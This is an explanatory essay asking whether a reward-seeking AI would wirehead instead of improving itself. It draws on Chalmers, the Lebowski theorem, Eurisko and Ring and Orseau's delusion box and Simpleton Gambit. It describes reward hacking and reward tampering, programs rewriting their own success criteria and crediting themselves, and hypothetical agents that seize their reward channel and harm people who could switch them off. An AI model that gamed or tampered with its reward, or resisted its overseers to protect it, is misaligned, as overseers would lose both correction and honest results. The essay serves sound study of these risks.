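# Would a Reward-Seeking AI Wirehead Instead of Improving Itself?

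## The intelligence explosion, reward and wireheading

An intelligence explosion is a rapid growth of machine intelligence to far above the human level, as AI systems build more capable AI systems, which do the same in turn. Some skeptics doubt that an AI would want to keep improving itself, even if it could. They argue that a reward-seeking AI able to reach the mechanism that delivers its reward would find it much easier to turn the reward up to its maximum than to become more intelligent, and would then have no reason to go on improving. Turning up one's own reward in this way is called wireheading, and one version of the claim is jokingly called the Lebowski theorem.

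### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make" and expected it to be built before 2000.

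Good moves here from "could" to "would". At most he has shown that the machine is able to design a better one, but he goes on as if it will do so: in his abstract, ultraintelligent machines simply will design all the later ones. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put that step in the open. He distinguishes three levels. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

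1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers avoids defining it as anything that would prevent an explosion, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

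Premise 3 expresses Good's idea. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the gap in intelligence between them. Chalmers argues that, absent defeaters, each AIₙ will create an AIₙ₊₁ at least δ more intelligent than itself. Enough steps of that size lead to AI++. If δ is a ratio, say 10% per generation, and AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 generations are enough.

An intelligence explosion requires that more intelligent systems be better designers, and by a large enough margin. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. If it fails, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence keeps rising but approaches a limit about 21% above where it began. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on this thesis, and that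 he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

### Where an explosion could fail

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three classes. Structural obstacles are failures of the growth process itself. Intelligence may have an upper limit near the human level, humans may not be intelligent enough to start the series, or returns may diminish as in the example above. He takes diminishing returns most seriously, but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the limit of what is possible.

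Correlation obstacles arise if the ability that grows does not matter much. For example, programming ability might explode without improving the ability to solve scientific or social problems. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, in which the capacity for growth exists but nobody uses it. Chalmers is inclined to think these are the most serious.

He divides defeaters into situational and motivational ones. Someone with the capacity to do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and in reasonably favorable circumstances, so an unused capacity must be due to either circumstances or motivation. Situational defeaters are unfavorable circumstances, such as a world war or an energy shortage. Motivational defeaters are a lack of motivation, or a contrary one. People might decide against building AI+, or governments might forbid it. AI+ systems might also be disinclined to create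 successors, perhaps because people designed them that way or because they are intelligent enough to see that successors are not in their interests.

Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, but he also thought it "far from obvious" that there would be any. He replied that a single AI+ which greatly values creating greater AI+ might be enough to continue the intelligence explosion.

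The wireheading argument proposes a motivational defeater. On this argument, a machine would not create successors because it could get what it wants with less effort. Chalmers mentions two other reasons, that the machine might fear its successors or that someone might have built in a reluctance to create them. A skeptic who makes the wireheading argument can accept the proportionality thesis, all three of Chalmers's premises and even his conclusion, because the conclusion holds only "absent defeaters". The skeptic still has to show that this defeater is real and that it would stop the systems that matter.

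### Reward signals and what an agent can do to them

Chalmers assumes only that AI systems have values of some sort, and he allows that even this may be anthropomorphism. The skeptic makes the narrower assumption that the machine values reward, in the reinforcement learning sense.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its attempts and adjusting it to score higher. Suppose a program is learning to summarize news articles, an example similar to one in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026). After each summary, a grader returns a number between 0 and 1, called the reward signal. If the program has recently averaged 0.4 and a summary that captures the article's main point receives 0.7, the training procedure adjusts the program to write that way more often, while a summary that misses the point and receives 0.1 leads it to write that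 way less often. After enough rounds, the program should write good summaries, provided that the grader can recognize them.

But the procedure uses only the score, and Africa and Ting distinguish two ways the program can raise it. The program can write better summaries, or it can interfere with the measurement. In their notation, the designers care about an intended reward R\*(s), which depends on the true state s of the world (here, how good the summary is). The agent receives an implemented reward R̃(o), which depends only on an observation o (here, the grader's output). A task-focused action affects o only through s, while a wireheading action affects o directly.

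Training of this kind need not produce a reward-seeking agent, which chooses its actions by how much future reward it expects from them. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward maximizer. An agent's horizon is how far ahead it counts reward, and with what weight. One common scheme multiplies each reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. If γ is 0.99 and no single reward exceeds 1, the whole future is worth at most 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. An agent that expects 0.7 on every summary forever values the future at 70. If it can fix the score at 1, the future is worth 100, and no amount of skill at summarizing can earn more.

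A utility function, unlike a reward signal, is a rule by which an agent ranks outcomes, and these may be states of the world that the agent never perceives. If the summarizer ranked outcomes by how well readers understood the news, a forged score of 1 would be worth nothing to it, since no reader would understand anything better. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) makes the related point that an agent without a reward signal has no exact counterpart to the current in a rat's brain, so the idea of wireheading applies to it only by a looser analogy.

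An agent can get an undeserved score without interfering with the measurement. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the goal to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the points would reflect progress in the race. The agent instead learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly. DeepMind (2020) describes this as reward shaping gone wrong. Designers often reward an agent for intermediate steps to make a goal easier to learn, and here those rewards changed which strategy was best.

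This is reward hacking, because the agent scored highly without doing what the score was meant to measure. The counter worked correctly and added the right number of points for each hit. If the agent had found where the game stores the score in memory and written a large number there, that would have been reward tampering, which means changing the process that produces or delivers the signal.

Wireheading is the extreme form of tampering, in which the agent sets its own reward at or near the maximum, whatever happens in the world. A summarizer that altered its grader to add 0.1 to scores below 0.9 would be tampering but not wireheading, because it could still earn more reward by writing better summaries.

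The term is also used more loosely. The Conversation applies "wireheading" to the circling boat as well, and Africa and Ting apply it to any manipulation of the measurement process, which they treat as a subset of reward hacking. The skeptic's argument requires the narrow sense, because an agent that has merely inflated its score can still benefit from becoming more capable. The motive to improve seems to disappear only when the reward can't rise any further.

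Africa and Ting distinguish tampering from the exploitation of a bad measure because the remedies differ. Engineers can replace a bad measure with a better one, but to prevent tampering they need a design in which the agent cannot control its reward signal at all. Suppose engineers reward a system for building more capable successors. If it games their test of capability, they can write a better test, but if it can overwrite the result, even a perfect test gives it no reason to build anything.

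### The rats and the word

The model for wireheading is an experiment on rats. The psychologist James Olds joined Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University in 1953, and Thompson (1999) reprints his account of the work in *James Olds*. Olds meant to study a part of the midbrain that controls sleep, but in one rat the electrode missed its target. He gave this rat a mild shock to the brain whenever it went to one corner of a large box, and it kept returning there. He could soon steer it almost anywhere in the box by rewarding each step in the right direction with another shock.

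He then starved the rat for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with food at the end of both arms. The rat received the shock halfway down the right arm. It learned to go to that point, stopped there every time, and never went on to the food.

Olds and Milner next gave rats a lever that stimulated their own brains, and published the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). The figure people remember, quoted by The Conversation, is 1,920 presses an hour, or roughly one every two seconds. But Olds recalled that the first rat pressed about once every five seconds, or some 720 times an hour, while rats with electrodes in certain regions of the hypothalamus later reached 2,000. When the experimenter cut the current, the first rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. No rats died in the original experiments, despite a popular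 story that they pressed until they starved. The Conversation does mention a 1971 study that seemed to show self-starvation.

The word "wirehead" came later, from science fiction. In Larry Niven's 1969 story "Death by Ecstasy", an investigator finds a friend dead in a locked apartment with a transformer plugged into his head. The man apparently starved while current ran through the pleasure center of his brain. Niven called such people wireheads, and AI researchers borrowed the term.

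Neuroscientists have come to doubt Olds's belief that he had found pleasure in the brain, a belief on which Niven's story depends. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, separates "wanting", the pull that a reward exerts on behavior, from "liking", the pleasure it gives, and argues that one can occur without the other. Under some conditions, cocaine addicts will work for doses too small to produce any feeling they can report. Researchers test for liking in animals by putting sugar solution into the mouth and watching for signs such as rhythmic tongue movements. *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* (2024) recounts how later studies pointed to wanting, without liking, as the better explanation of behavior under hypothalamic stimulation, so the rats may have felt little besides craving.

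This does not weaken the skeptic's argument, which requires only that reward governs what a program does, not that the program enjoys it. If anything, a signal that drives behavior without being enjoyed is closer to how reward works in a machine. The rats are a weaker guide to how an agent would come to wirehead. Olds implanted the electrode, supplied the lever and kept the current on, so the rat only had to discover that pressing the lever worked. An AI would have to find the mechanism behind its reward and learn to change it.

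## The skeptic's argument, premise by premise

### From a joke to an argument

The Lebowski theorem began as a tweet by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who wrote that no superintelligent AI would "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He named the idea after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a blog post about the tweet, describes it as a tongue-in-cheek reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had imagined an AI that wants paperclips, keeps improving itself to get more of them, and eventually turns the Earth and parts of space into paperclip factories. Bach's AI would see how much work that is and make itself stop caring about paperclips. The post also mentions an earlier version of the idea in Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), where a dim machine does as it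 is told but a smart one first works out whether it would be easier to get out of the task.

Bach developed the idea further in *The Ghost in the Machine*, a talk at the hacker conference 35C3 in December 2018. His example was a monk who spends 20 years learning to generate all possible pleasure in his own mind, and so never has children. Bach argued that evolution removes such people, so the humans who remain can be very smart and still rather stupid about what they want. He thought AI was different, and asked how long people could keep a machine smarter than themselves working before it opted out of its reward function. He suggested that cryptography might secure the function, but he wasn't sure this would hold against an AI that could alter its own hardware.

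None of this is yet an argument against an intelligence explosion, because Bach's theorem covers only systems that are already superintelligent. He was worried about getting useful work out of them. An AI could go through an intelligence explosion and then wirehead without contradicting the theorem. The joke also conflates two things an AI might do. An AI that makes itself stop caring about paperclips has changed its goal, and whether an agent would ever agree to that is the problem of goal preservation. The skeptic's argument depends on the other case, in which the AI sets its reward signal to the maximum and may have been pursuing that signal all along.

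The theorem bears on self-improvement only if it applies before a system becomes superintelligent, and the safety-valve thesis claims that it does. On this view, superintelligence would come at the end of a long training process, and at some point in that process a system becomes smart enough to hack its reward. After that, greater intelligence is of no use to it, so it never becomes very dangerous. This is awkward for safety research, because if engineers make tampering harder, a system that can't cheat may keep improving until it is a real threat. Moderate progress in AI safety could then be worse than very little.

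*The Lebowski Theorem*, a 2022 LessWrong post, reconstructs the argument, which it calls a "folk" one, as charitably as it can without endorsing it. Its version reaches a different conclusion, that the most likely way for advanced AI to go wrong is wireheading that causes no catastrophe. The reasoning is that an AI capable of killing everyone to make paperclips could more easily bribe a person to change its source code, copy itself with an easier reward function, or fire gamma rays at its own memory to max out its reward counter.

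The post also gives the skeptic an argument against people who worry about AI. They believe engineers will struggle to build reliable safeguards into an AI's goals, yet they expect a chess machine to grasp what winning "really" means and refuse to edit its count of games won. The skeptic asks why a machine that can hold on to the real meaning of chess couldn't also hold on to the real meaning of safety. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI might hold firmly to a goal about the world that isn't the one its designers intended, and that would be enough to make it both dangerous and uninterested in wireheading.

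### Earlier work on wireheading in machines

People who wrote about the problem before Bach mostly wanted to prevent it. In *The Wirehead Problem*, Tyler asks how to stop a superintelligence from short-circuiting its own reward, assuming it has complete access to its inner workings. If its task is to find as many prime numbers as possible, and a counter records how many it has found, it could increase the counter without testing any numbers. Tyler thinks that to resist this, a system must judge any change to its goals by its current goals, and those goals must describe the state of affairs people want rather than a proxy such as the counter. He thinks the main difficulty is describing the goal, but he admits that nobody has rigorously proved that real systems would keep stable goals once they could modify themselves.

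In his 2013 survey of this literature, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concludes that wireheading remains unsolved for rational self-improving optimizers above a certain capacity. His two examples from real machines come from Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s that could change its own heuristics and goals. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often found it idle in the morning. It had rewritten its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and doing nothing satisfied those rules perfectly. Another time, a rule arose that only searched for highly rated rules and listed itself among their proposers, so it was credited with almost anything that went well. Lenat moved the reward function's code to where Eurisko could not modify it.

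Eurisko's idle nights closely resemble the skeptic's prediction, since a program that could improve itself changed its standard of success and stopped. But on Lenat's account, Eurisko changed the rule first and only then found that idleness satisfied it. The skeptic expects an advanced AI to compare improvement with tampering and choose tampering, and Eurisko made no such comparison.

Yampolskiy disputed a growing consensus that an agent able to foresee the effects of modifying itself would refuse to wirehead. He objected that no agent can foresee those effects perfectly. Even if a machine judged 99% of its self-modifications correctly, he argued, it would go astray as soon as it was turned on, because it would make trillions of decisions a second. But this calculation counts every decision as a decision about self-modification, and a careful machine could make those rarely and check them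 at length. Most botched changes would also presumably just break something rather than leave the reward signal stuck at its maximum. Yampolskiy's argument gives a reason to doubt that an AI's goals would stay fixed, but it offers little support for expecting wireheading in particular.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) proposes a different motive for stopping: an AI would fear its improved successor, whose goals might conflict with its own, for the same reasons that people fear advanced AI. This argument is based on danger rather than satisfaction, so it could apply even to a system with no reward signal.

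### The five premises

None of these versions sets out everything needed to show that wireheading would prevent an intelligence explosion. A complete argument has five premises:

1. AIM: The system seeks its reward signal.
2. ACCESS: It can alter that signal before it can greatly improve itself.
3. COST: Altering the signal is the better bargain.
4. REST: Once the signal is at its maximum, more capability has no further use to the system.
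5. GENERALITY: All of this holds of every system that could carry improvement forward.

Conclusion: Recursive self-improvement stalls.

The conclusion does follow from the premises. Any system that could continue the series picks whatever it expects to bring the most reward (AIM). It can tamper with its reward signal while its abilities are still modest (ACCESS), and tampering beats the alternatives, including improving first and tampering later (COST). So it sets its signal to the maximum. It then has no reason to become more capable or to build a more capable successor (REST). The same is true of every other system that might have taken over the work (GENERALITY).

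REST needs a slightly strong reading. An agent that gains nothing from improving itself may also lose nothing by it, so it would be indifferent and might improve anyway. The skeptic has to add that improvement reduces the reward or puts it at risk, even if only a little.

COST is about expected reward, although Bach's word "harder" suggests effort, which a reward-seeking agent need not mind. With the discount factor of 0.99 used earlier, an agent that earns 0.7 per step by honest work has a future worth 70. Suppose it could try to set its reward signal permanently to 1, with an 80% chance of success, and that failure would end all reward. Trying now is worth 80, so tampering beats honest work. Now suppose that ten steps of self-improvement, during which the agent still earns 0.7 per step, would raise the chance of success to 99%. Waiting is then worth about 96, so the agent will improve itself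 before it tampers.

### What is left without each premise

If AIM is false, an AI has no reason to forge its reward signal, and the skeptic's argument applies only to machines that do seek reward, which might be rare. Salib expects training to select against such machines, because developers will discard systems that visibly wirehead early on, and the remaining systems are more likely to have learned goals that were merely correlated with reward. Yampolskiy, on the other hand, raises the possibility that an agent that fully understood its own design might conclude that its overall purpose is to fulfill goals in general, and swap its present goal for an easier one. The skeptic's argument would then apply to almost any goal-directed system, but Yampolskiy does not explain why an agent that wants paperclips would care about fulfilling goals in general.

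Without ACCESS, the explosion can come first and the wireheading afterward. Strictly, the Lebowski theorem implies no more than that. Yampolskiy thinks that hiding or hardwiring the reward function will probably work for systems below the human level but will fail for superintelligent ones, which could break the protection or get a third party to do it. If he is right, a system gains access only after most of the improvement that the skeptic wanted to rule out.

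Without COST, a system can tamper but does better, at least for now, by doing something else. It may get more reward by doing its task as intended, or, like the agent in the example, it may do best by becoming more capable before it tries to tamper.

Dropping REST weakens the argument more, because wireheading could then become a reason for self-improvement. An agent with a perfect score may still want to keep it for longer, and greater capability could help it do so. There may also be no perfect score. Yampolskiy describes a machine that converts the matter of the universe into memory to store an ever larger number as its reward.

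Without GENERALITY, some systems stop improving themselves and others continue, so the argument supports at most a delay. Bach's monks did not end human reproduction, since other people kept having children, and Chalmers's single willing AI+ might likewise keep the intelligence explosion going. Yampolskiy expects machines that don't wirehead to outcompete those that do and to keep improving, but he adds that a superintelligence without rivals would not face that competitive pressure.

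GENERALITY also has to hold after people respond to a machine that stops working. Lenat did not leave Eurisko idle. Yampolskiy reports the view that nobody would have a reason to fund machines that only collect counterfeit reward, but investors would then have a strong reason to fund machines that don't. The skeptic therefore has to show that no amount of redesign would produce a system that keeps working.

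### Three different claims about wireheading

People discussing the Lebowski theorem often conflate three claims: that AI will wirehead, that a wireheading AI is harmless, and that wireheading stops an intelligence explosion.

Only the claim about an intelligence explosion requires all five premises. An AI will wirehead if it seeks its reward signal, gains access to it at some point, and finds tampering the better option. This can happen before or after the AI becomes superintelligent, whether or not other systems do the same. Tyler and Yampolskiy both took wireheading seriously, but neither inferred that self-improvement would stall.

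REST is not enough to make an agent harmless. An agent with no use for greater capability may still have a use for money, electricity or the absence of people who could switch it off. Tyler compares wireheads to heroin addicts, who have short-circuited their reward but still need cash, which can lead to crime and violence. Yampolskiy lists the possibility that a system would subdue or kill everyone to protect its reward channel. *Wireheading as containment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes wireheading as a safety measure. It argues that any capable optimizer that reflects on itself will find simulated success faster and more reliable than real success, and suggests that this might leave it inert. But the post grants that the objection raised on the Alignment Forum in 2019 still stands on present hardware, because a system that has seized its reward has something very valuable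 to protect and might protect it aggressively.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix the objective. But it argues that once capabilities are advanced enough, pursuing a fixed consequentialist objective, which ranks actions by their outcomes, tends to end in catastrophe. The paper is about misspecified objectives in general, not wireheading specifically, but its argument counts against inferring from today's harmless cases that a far more capable system would be harmless too.

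An AI that stops improving itself could also still be dangerous. It might seize its reward channel and kill anyone who could interfere without ever becoming more capable, which would be a catastrophe without an intelligence explosion. Or it might stay harmlessly at its maximum reward while self-improvement continues elsewhere, with another laboratory's system building its own successors.

Some recent safety proposals assume that a reward-seeking AI is easy to satisfy, but don't expect it to stop working once satisfied. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers give an AI the things it wants that are easy to provide, possibly including reward, as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously, so that it has less reason to work against them. *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, from the AI safety organization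 Redwood Research, proposes steering any reward hacking that training produces toward a benign form that developers can satiate. Redwood hopes this would make the AI more useful for work that is hard to check, such as AI safety research. If a satisfied reward-seeker can still do research for the people who run it, it could also help them build a more capable AI, even with nothing to gain from the result.

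## What the AIXI models show about reward tampering

AIXI seeks its reward signal by definition, so AIM is true of it. In 2011 the computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued that such an agent would give itself the maximum reward if it could rewrite its own inputs. Their argument is the most precise version of the skeptic's idea, but it covers less of the skeptic's case than it seems to.

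### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI and its environment take turns. The agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation that includes a reward between 0 and 1. The record of all actions and observations so far is the history, h.

The agent doesn't know what environment it is in, but it assumes that some computer program produces its observations. It considers every program q that would have output exactly the observations in its history, given the actions it took. Each program has a weight of 2^−|q|, where |q| is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler explanations count for more.

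To predict what will follow an action a, the agent adds up the weights of the remaining programs that would output a given observation o, and divides by the total weight of the remaining programs. The result is the probability ρ(o | ha). The agent then plans with two equations:

v(h) = w · u(h) + max over a of v(ha)

v(ha) = sum over o of ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

Here u(h) is the utility of the latest step, which for AIXI is the reward. The weight w sets the horizon. In the simplest case, it is 1 for the next m steps and 0 after that. In the first equation, the value of a history is its latest reward plus the value of the best available action. In the second, the value of an action is the average value of what might follow it. Each equation uses the other, so the calculation covers every possible future up to the horizon. AIXI takes the action with the highest value.

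Suppose only two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. In both programs, the action "left" gives a reward of 0.5. "Right" gives 0 in the shorter program and 1 in the longer one. Over a single step, the expected reward is 0.5 for left and 0.2 for right. Over ten steps, always going left gives a total of 5. Going right once and then sticking with whichever action turns out to be better gives an expected total of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.5, or 5.6. AIXI therefore goes right first, because it will learn which program is correct. In this example, it does so whenever its horizon is longer than four steps.

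No computer can run AIXI, since it would have to consider every possible program. Hutter's survey *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls it a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem but more a definition than an algorithm. In one sense AIXI is optimal, since no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Aslanides's master's thesis *AIXIJS* (2016), supervised by Hutter and Jan Leike, notes that AIXI doesn't explore enough to guarantee optimal behavior in the long run, and that it can perform poorly if its initial weights are badly chosen.

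### The delusion box

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, according to the LessWrong wiki entry *delusion box*. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) later formalized this argument in AIXI's mathematics.

They divide the environment into an inner environment, which contains the agent's task, and a delusion box, which all observations pass through on their way to the agent. The box stands for any mechanism that lets an agent change its own inputs. Each action consists of an ordinary action in the inner environment and a program for the box to run. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace any observation with any other. Nothing in the inner environment can access this program.

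Ring and Orseau then give the box to four agents. All four predict and plan in the same way, differing only in what they count as utility and when.

| Agent | Utility at each step | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in the latest observation | The next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations satisfy a goal, which can happen only once; otherwise 0 | All future steps, each worth half as much as the one before |
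| Prediction-seeking | 1 for a correct prediction of its next observation; otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the total weight of the environments that still fit the history | Only the step m steps ahead |

AIXI, the reinforcement-learning agent with the program weights described above, can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step, whatever happens in the inner environment. Hibbard considers this a precise analogy to the rat's lever.

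The agent isn't born knowing that it has a box, so the argument depends on how confident it is that there is one. Call this probability P(DB), and let r̄ be the reward per step that the agent expects if a box exists but it leaves the box alone. If the agent tries to use the box, it earns 1 per step if the box exists and, at worst, 0 if it doesn't. Using the box is therefore worth at least P(DB) per step. If the agent doesn't try, it earns r̄ per step if the box exists and, at best, 1 if it doesn't. Leaving the box alone is therefore worth at most P(DB) · r̄ + 1 − P(DB). The agent is certain to use the box once the first figure is larger:

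P(DB) > P(DB) · r̄ + 1 − P(DB)

P(DB) · (2 − r̄) > 1

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work yields a reward of 0.5 per step, the agent will use the box once it is more than 67% sure that the box exists. If honest work yields 0.9, it has to be 91% sure. The threshold is never below 50%, and it approaches 100% as the reward for honest work approaches the maximum. An agent that is good at its job therefore needs more evidence before it tampers, but enough evidence will persuade any agent that gets less than the maximum from honest work.

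Ring and Orseau give this threshold as an upper limit, saying that the agent will use the box "no later than" this point. Their assumptions favor honest work by allowing it to earn the maximum reward of 1 in a world without a box, even if it earns only 0.5 in a world with one. If honest work earns r̄ in both worlds, the condition becomes P(DB) > r̄, and an agent that earns 0.5 will tamper once the probability of a box exceeds 50%, rather than 67%. If the agent also loses no reward by trying a nonexistent box, any probability above zero is enough.

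The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal, but it uses the box too. Its goal is a condition on its observations, so it can program the box to show it observations that meet the condition. Suppose the shortest such series takes n steps and honest work would take l steps. Utility halves with each step of delay, so using the box has an expected utility of at least P(DB) · 2^−n, while honest work has a utility of 2^−l. The agent is certain to use the box if P(DB) > 2^(n−l). If it can fake success in 3 steps and honest work would take 10, the threshold is 2^−7, or less than 1%. An agent that discounts delay this steeply and has a slow task therefore needs much less evidence than the reward maximizer did.

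This result extends the skeptic's argument beyond reward-seeking agents, but only to agents whose goals concern what they observe. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) starts from this limit and proposes defining utility over the agent's model of the world.

The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to make its world easier to predict. A predictor makes about −log ρ(q) mistakes while learning an unknown environment, because each mistake rules out environments that hold at least half of the remaining weight. With AIXI's weights, learning a world whose program is a million bits long could take around a million mistakes. Learning only that the world contains a box takes fewer. Once the agent is more than 50% sure that the box exists, it programs the box to output something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros, and no longer has to learn the rest of the world.

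Only the knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the box alone. It gains utility by ruling out possible environments. It already knows what observations it would program into the box, so seeing them can't rule out any environment that contains a box. To learn which of those environments it is in, it has to observe the real one. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau summed this up by saying that an agent can easily fake rewards but cannot fake knowledge. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property, but he wasn't sure.

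Orseau also admitted that this agent can be deluded by noise, which it can mistake for information. It might stare at a detuned television forever, so it works properly only in deterministic environments. At the time, he was finishing a paper with Tor Lattimore and Hutter on a version for random environments. Aslanides later ran agents of both kinds in a small simulated world with a source of noise. The two older agents got stuck on the noise and did not explore, while the newer one explored normally.

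Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. Orseau (2011) later proved in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that, for a class of horizons, such an agent behaves optimally in the long run. Hibbard was less enthusiastic, because people want agents that do many different things for them, and a knowledge-seeker has a very specialized aim. But even one such agent is a problem for GENERALITY, because it has complete control of its inputs and still has something to gain from the real world.

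When they use the box, the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace what they see, so they blind themselves. The reward maximizer only has to replace its reward number and can let all other information through. Ring and Orseau point out that, unlike a human drug user, it doesn't lose its ability to reason. An AI that wireheaded this way could still see what people were doing and make plans about it.

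### The Simpleton Gambit

An agent with a delusion box cheats but remains as intelligent as before. A companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), examines whether an agent would give up its intelligence as well. In its thought experiment, the Simpleton Gambit, a trusted scientist who has won a Nobel Prize offers you an operation. It will make you perfectly happy forever, or all-knowing or immortal if you prefer, but you will be as intelligent as a stone. There is also a small chance that it will go wrong.

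The formal version appeared in the same conference proceedings as the delusion box (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, eds., 2011). In it, the agent's output at each step includes the program it will run at the next. The environment can read and respond to this program but can't change it. The agent can therefore turn itself into a "simpleton", a program that takes the same action forever.

Suppose one possible environment gives the reward maximizer a reward of 1 at every step if it has become a simpleton, and the usual r̄ if it has not. The calculation is the same as for the delusion box. Becoming a simpleton is worth at least the probability that the agent is in this environment, and refusing is worth at most as much as leaving the box alone was. The agent therefore becomes a simpleton if it assigns this environment a probability above 1/(2 − r̄). If its usual reward is 0.5, it will give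 up its ability to choose actions when it is more than 67% sure that it will be rewarded for doing so.

The goal-seeking agent accepts self-modification only for goals that it cannot reach any other way. It tries the other ways first, and as they fail, it comes to consider environments in which self-modification achieves the goal the most probable.

The knowledge-seeking agent, which resisted the delusion box, also accepts the offer to become a simpleton. In its version, the environment produces very complex observations if the agent is a simpleton and very simple ones otherwise. Once the agent has learned almost everything it can in its present form, it can learn much more only by modifying itself. It then becomes a simpleton to get the complex observations, although it will no longer be able to use them.

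Orseau and Ring could not determine whether the prediction-seeking agent would accept the offer. A version that already knew its true environment would accept immediately if simpletons were given an easier world to predict. But an agent that has to learn about the offer may already predict well enough not to need it by the time it understands it. The survival agent, whose only aim is to preserve its own code, always refuses because accepting would change that code.

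AlexMennen's LessWrong wiki entry *Simpleton Gambit* gives a simpler account, in which any utility-maximizing agent would accept the offer because accepting has the highest utility. The survival agent is a counterexample because it maximizes a utility function but refuses. The entry explains the main danger well, which is that an agent that accepts because it wrongly believes the offer loses the ability to correct its mistake.

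That danger led Orseau and Ring to conclude that no reward maximizer can do well in every environment. An agent that never accepts the offer misses out when it is genuine, while one that ever accepts could get no reward for eternity if the offer is false. They also found that the usual standard of optimality fails, because it compares a learning agent with one that knows the true environment but has the same history. An agent that turned itself into a simpleton on the first step would score perfectly, since the agent it was compared with would by then be a simpleton too.

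The gambit gives REST some support. A reward maximizer values its intelligence only as a means to reward, and will give it up for enough reward. But someone else must then keep supplying that reward. A simpleton can't repair its power supply or notice that the reward has stopped, so the trade makes sense only in a world that can be trusted forever. Ring and Orseau argue that when the environment can rewrite the agent's code, a reward maximizer with a delusion box comes to behave like a survival agent rather than becoming content and inert.

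### A wireheading tile

Aslanides's thesis demonstrates the reward maximizer's choice using AIXIjs, a program that runs scaled-down relatives of AIXI in a web browser. These agents consider a limited set of possible environments instead of every program, and sample possible futures instead of working through them all. A typical agent moves around a maze of square tiles, looking for a dispenser that gives reward. In the standard 10-by-10 maze, the dispenser gives reward 75% of the time.

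For the wireheading demonstration, Aslanides added a blue "self-modification" tile. Once the agent steps on it, it perceives every situation as maximally rewarding. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it searches for the dispenser as usual until the blue tile is within six steps, then abandons the search and goes straight to the tile. After that it does nothing useful, because every action seems equally rewarding.

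The demonstration confirms that the mathematics works as expected in a running program. It is weak evidence about when a real system would tamper, because the timing depended on where Aslanides had put the tile and how far ahead the agent could plan. The agent did its intended task while the tile was out of range, and it didn't need to become more intelligent to reach it.

### The choice AIXI never faces

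Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems with proofs, and Hibbard agrees that the arguments are not complete proofs. This hardly matters for the reward maximizer, because the argument is a few lines of algebra and, as Hibbard notes, doesn't depend on AIXI's particular way of weighting programs. The result for the knowledge-seeker is less secure, because Ring and Orseau argue directly only for a version that knows its true environment and expect the learning version to behave similarly.

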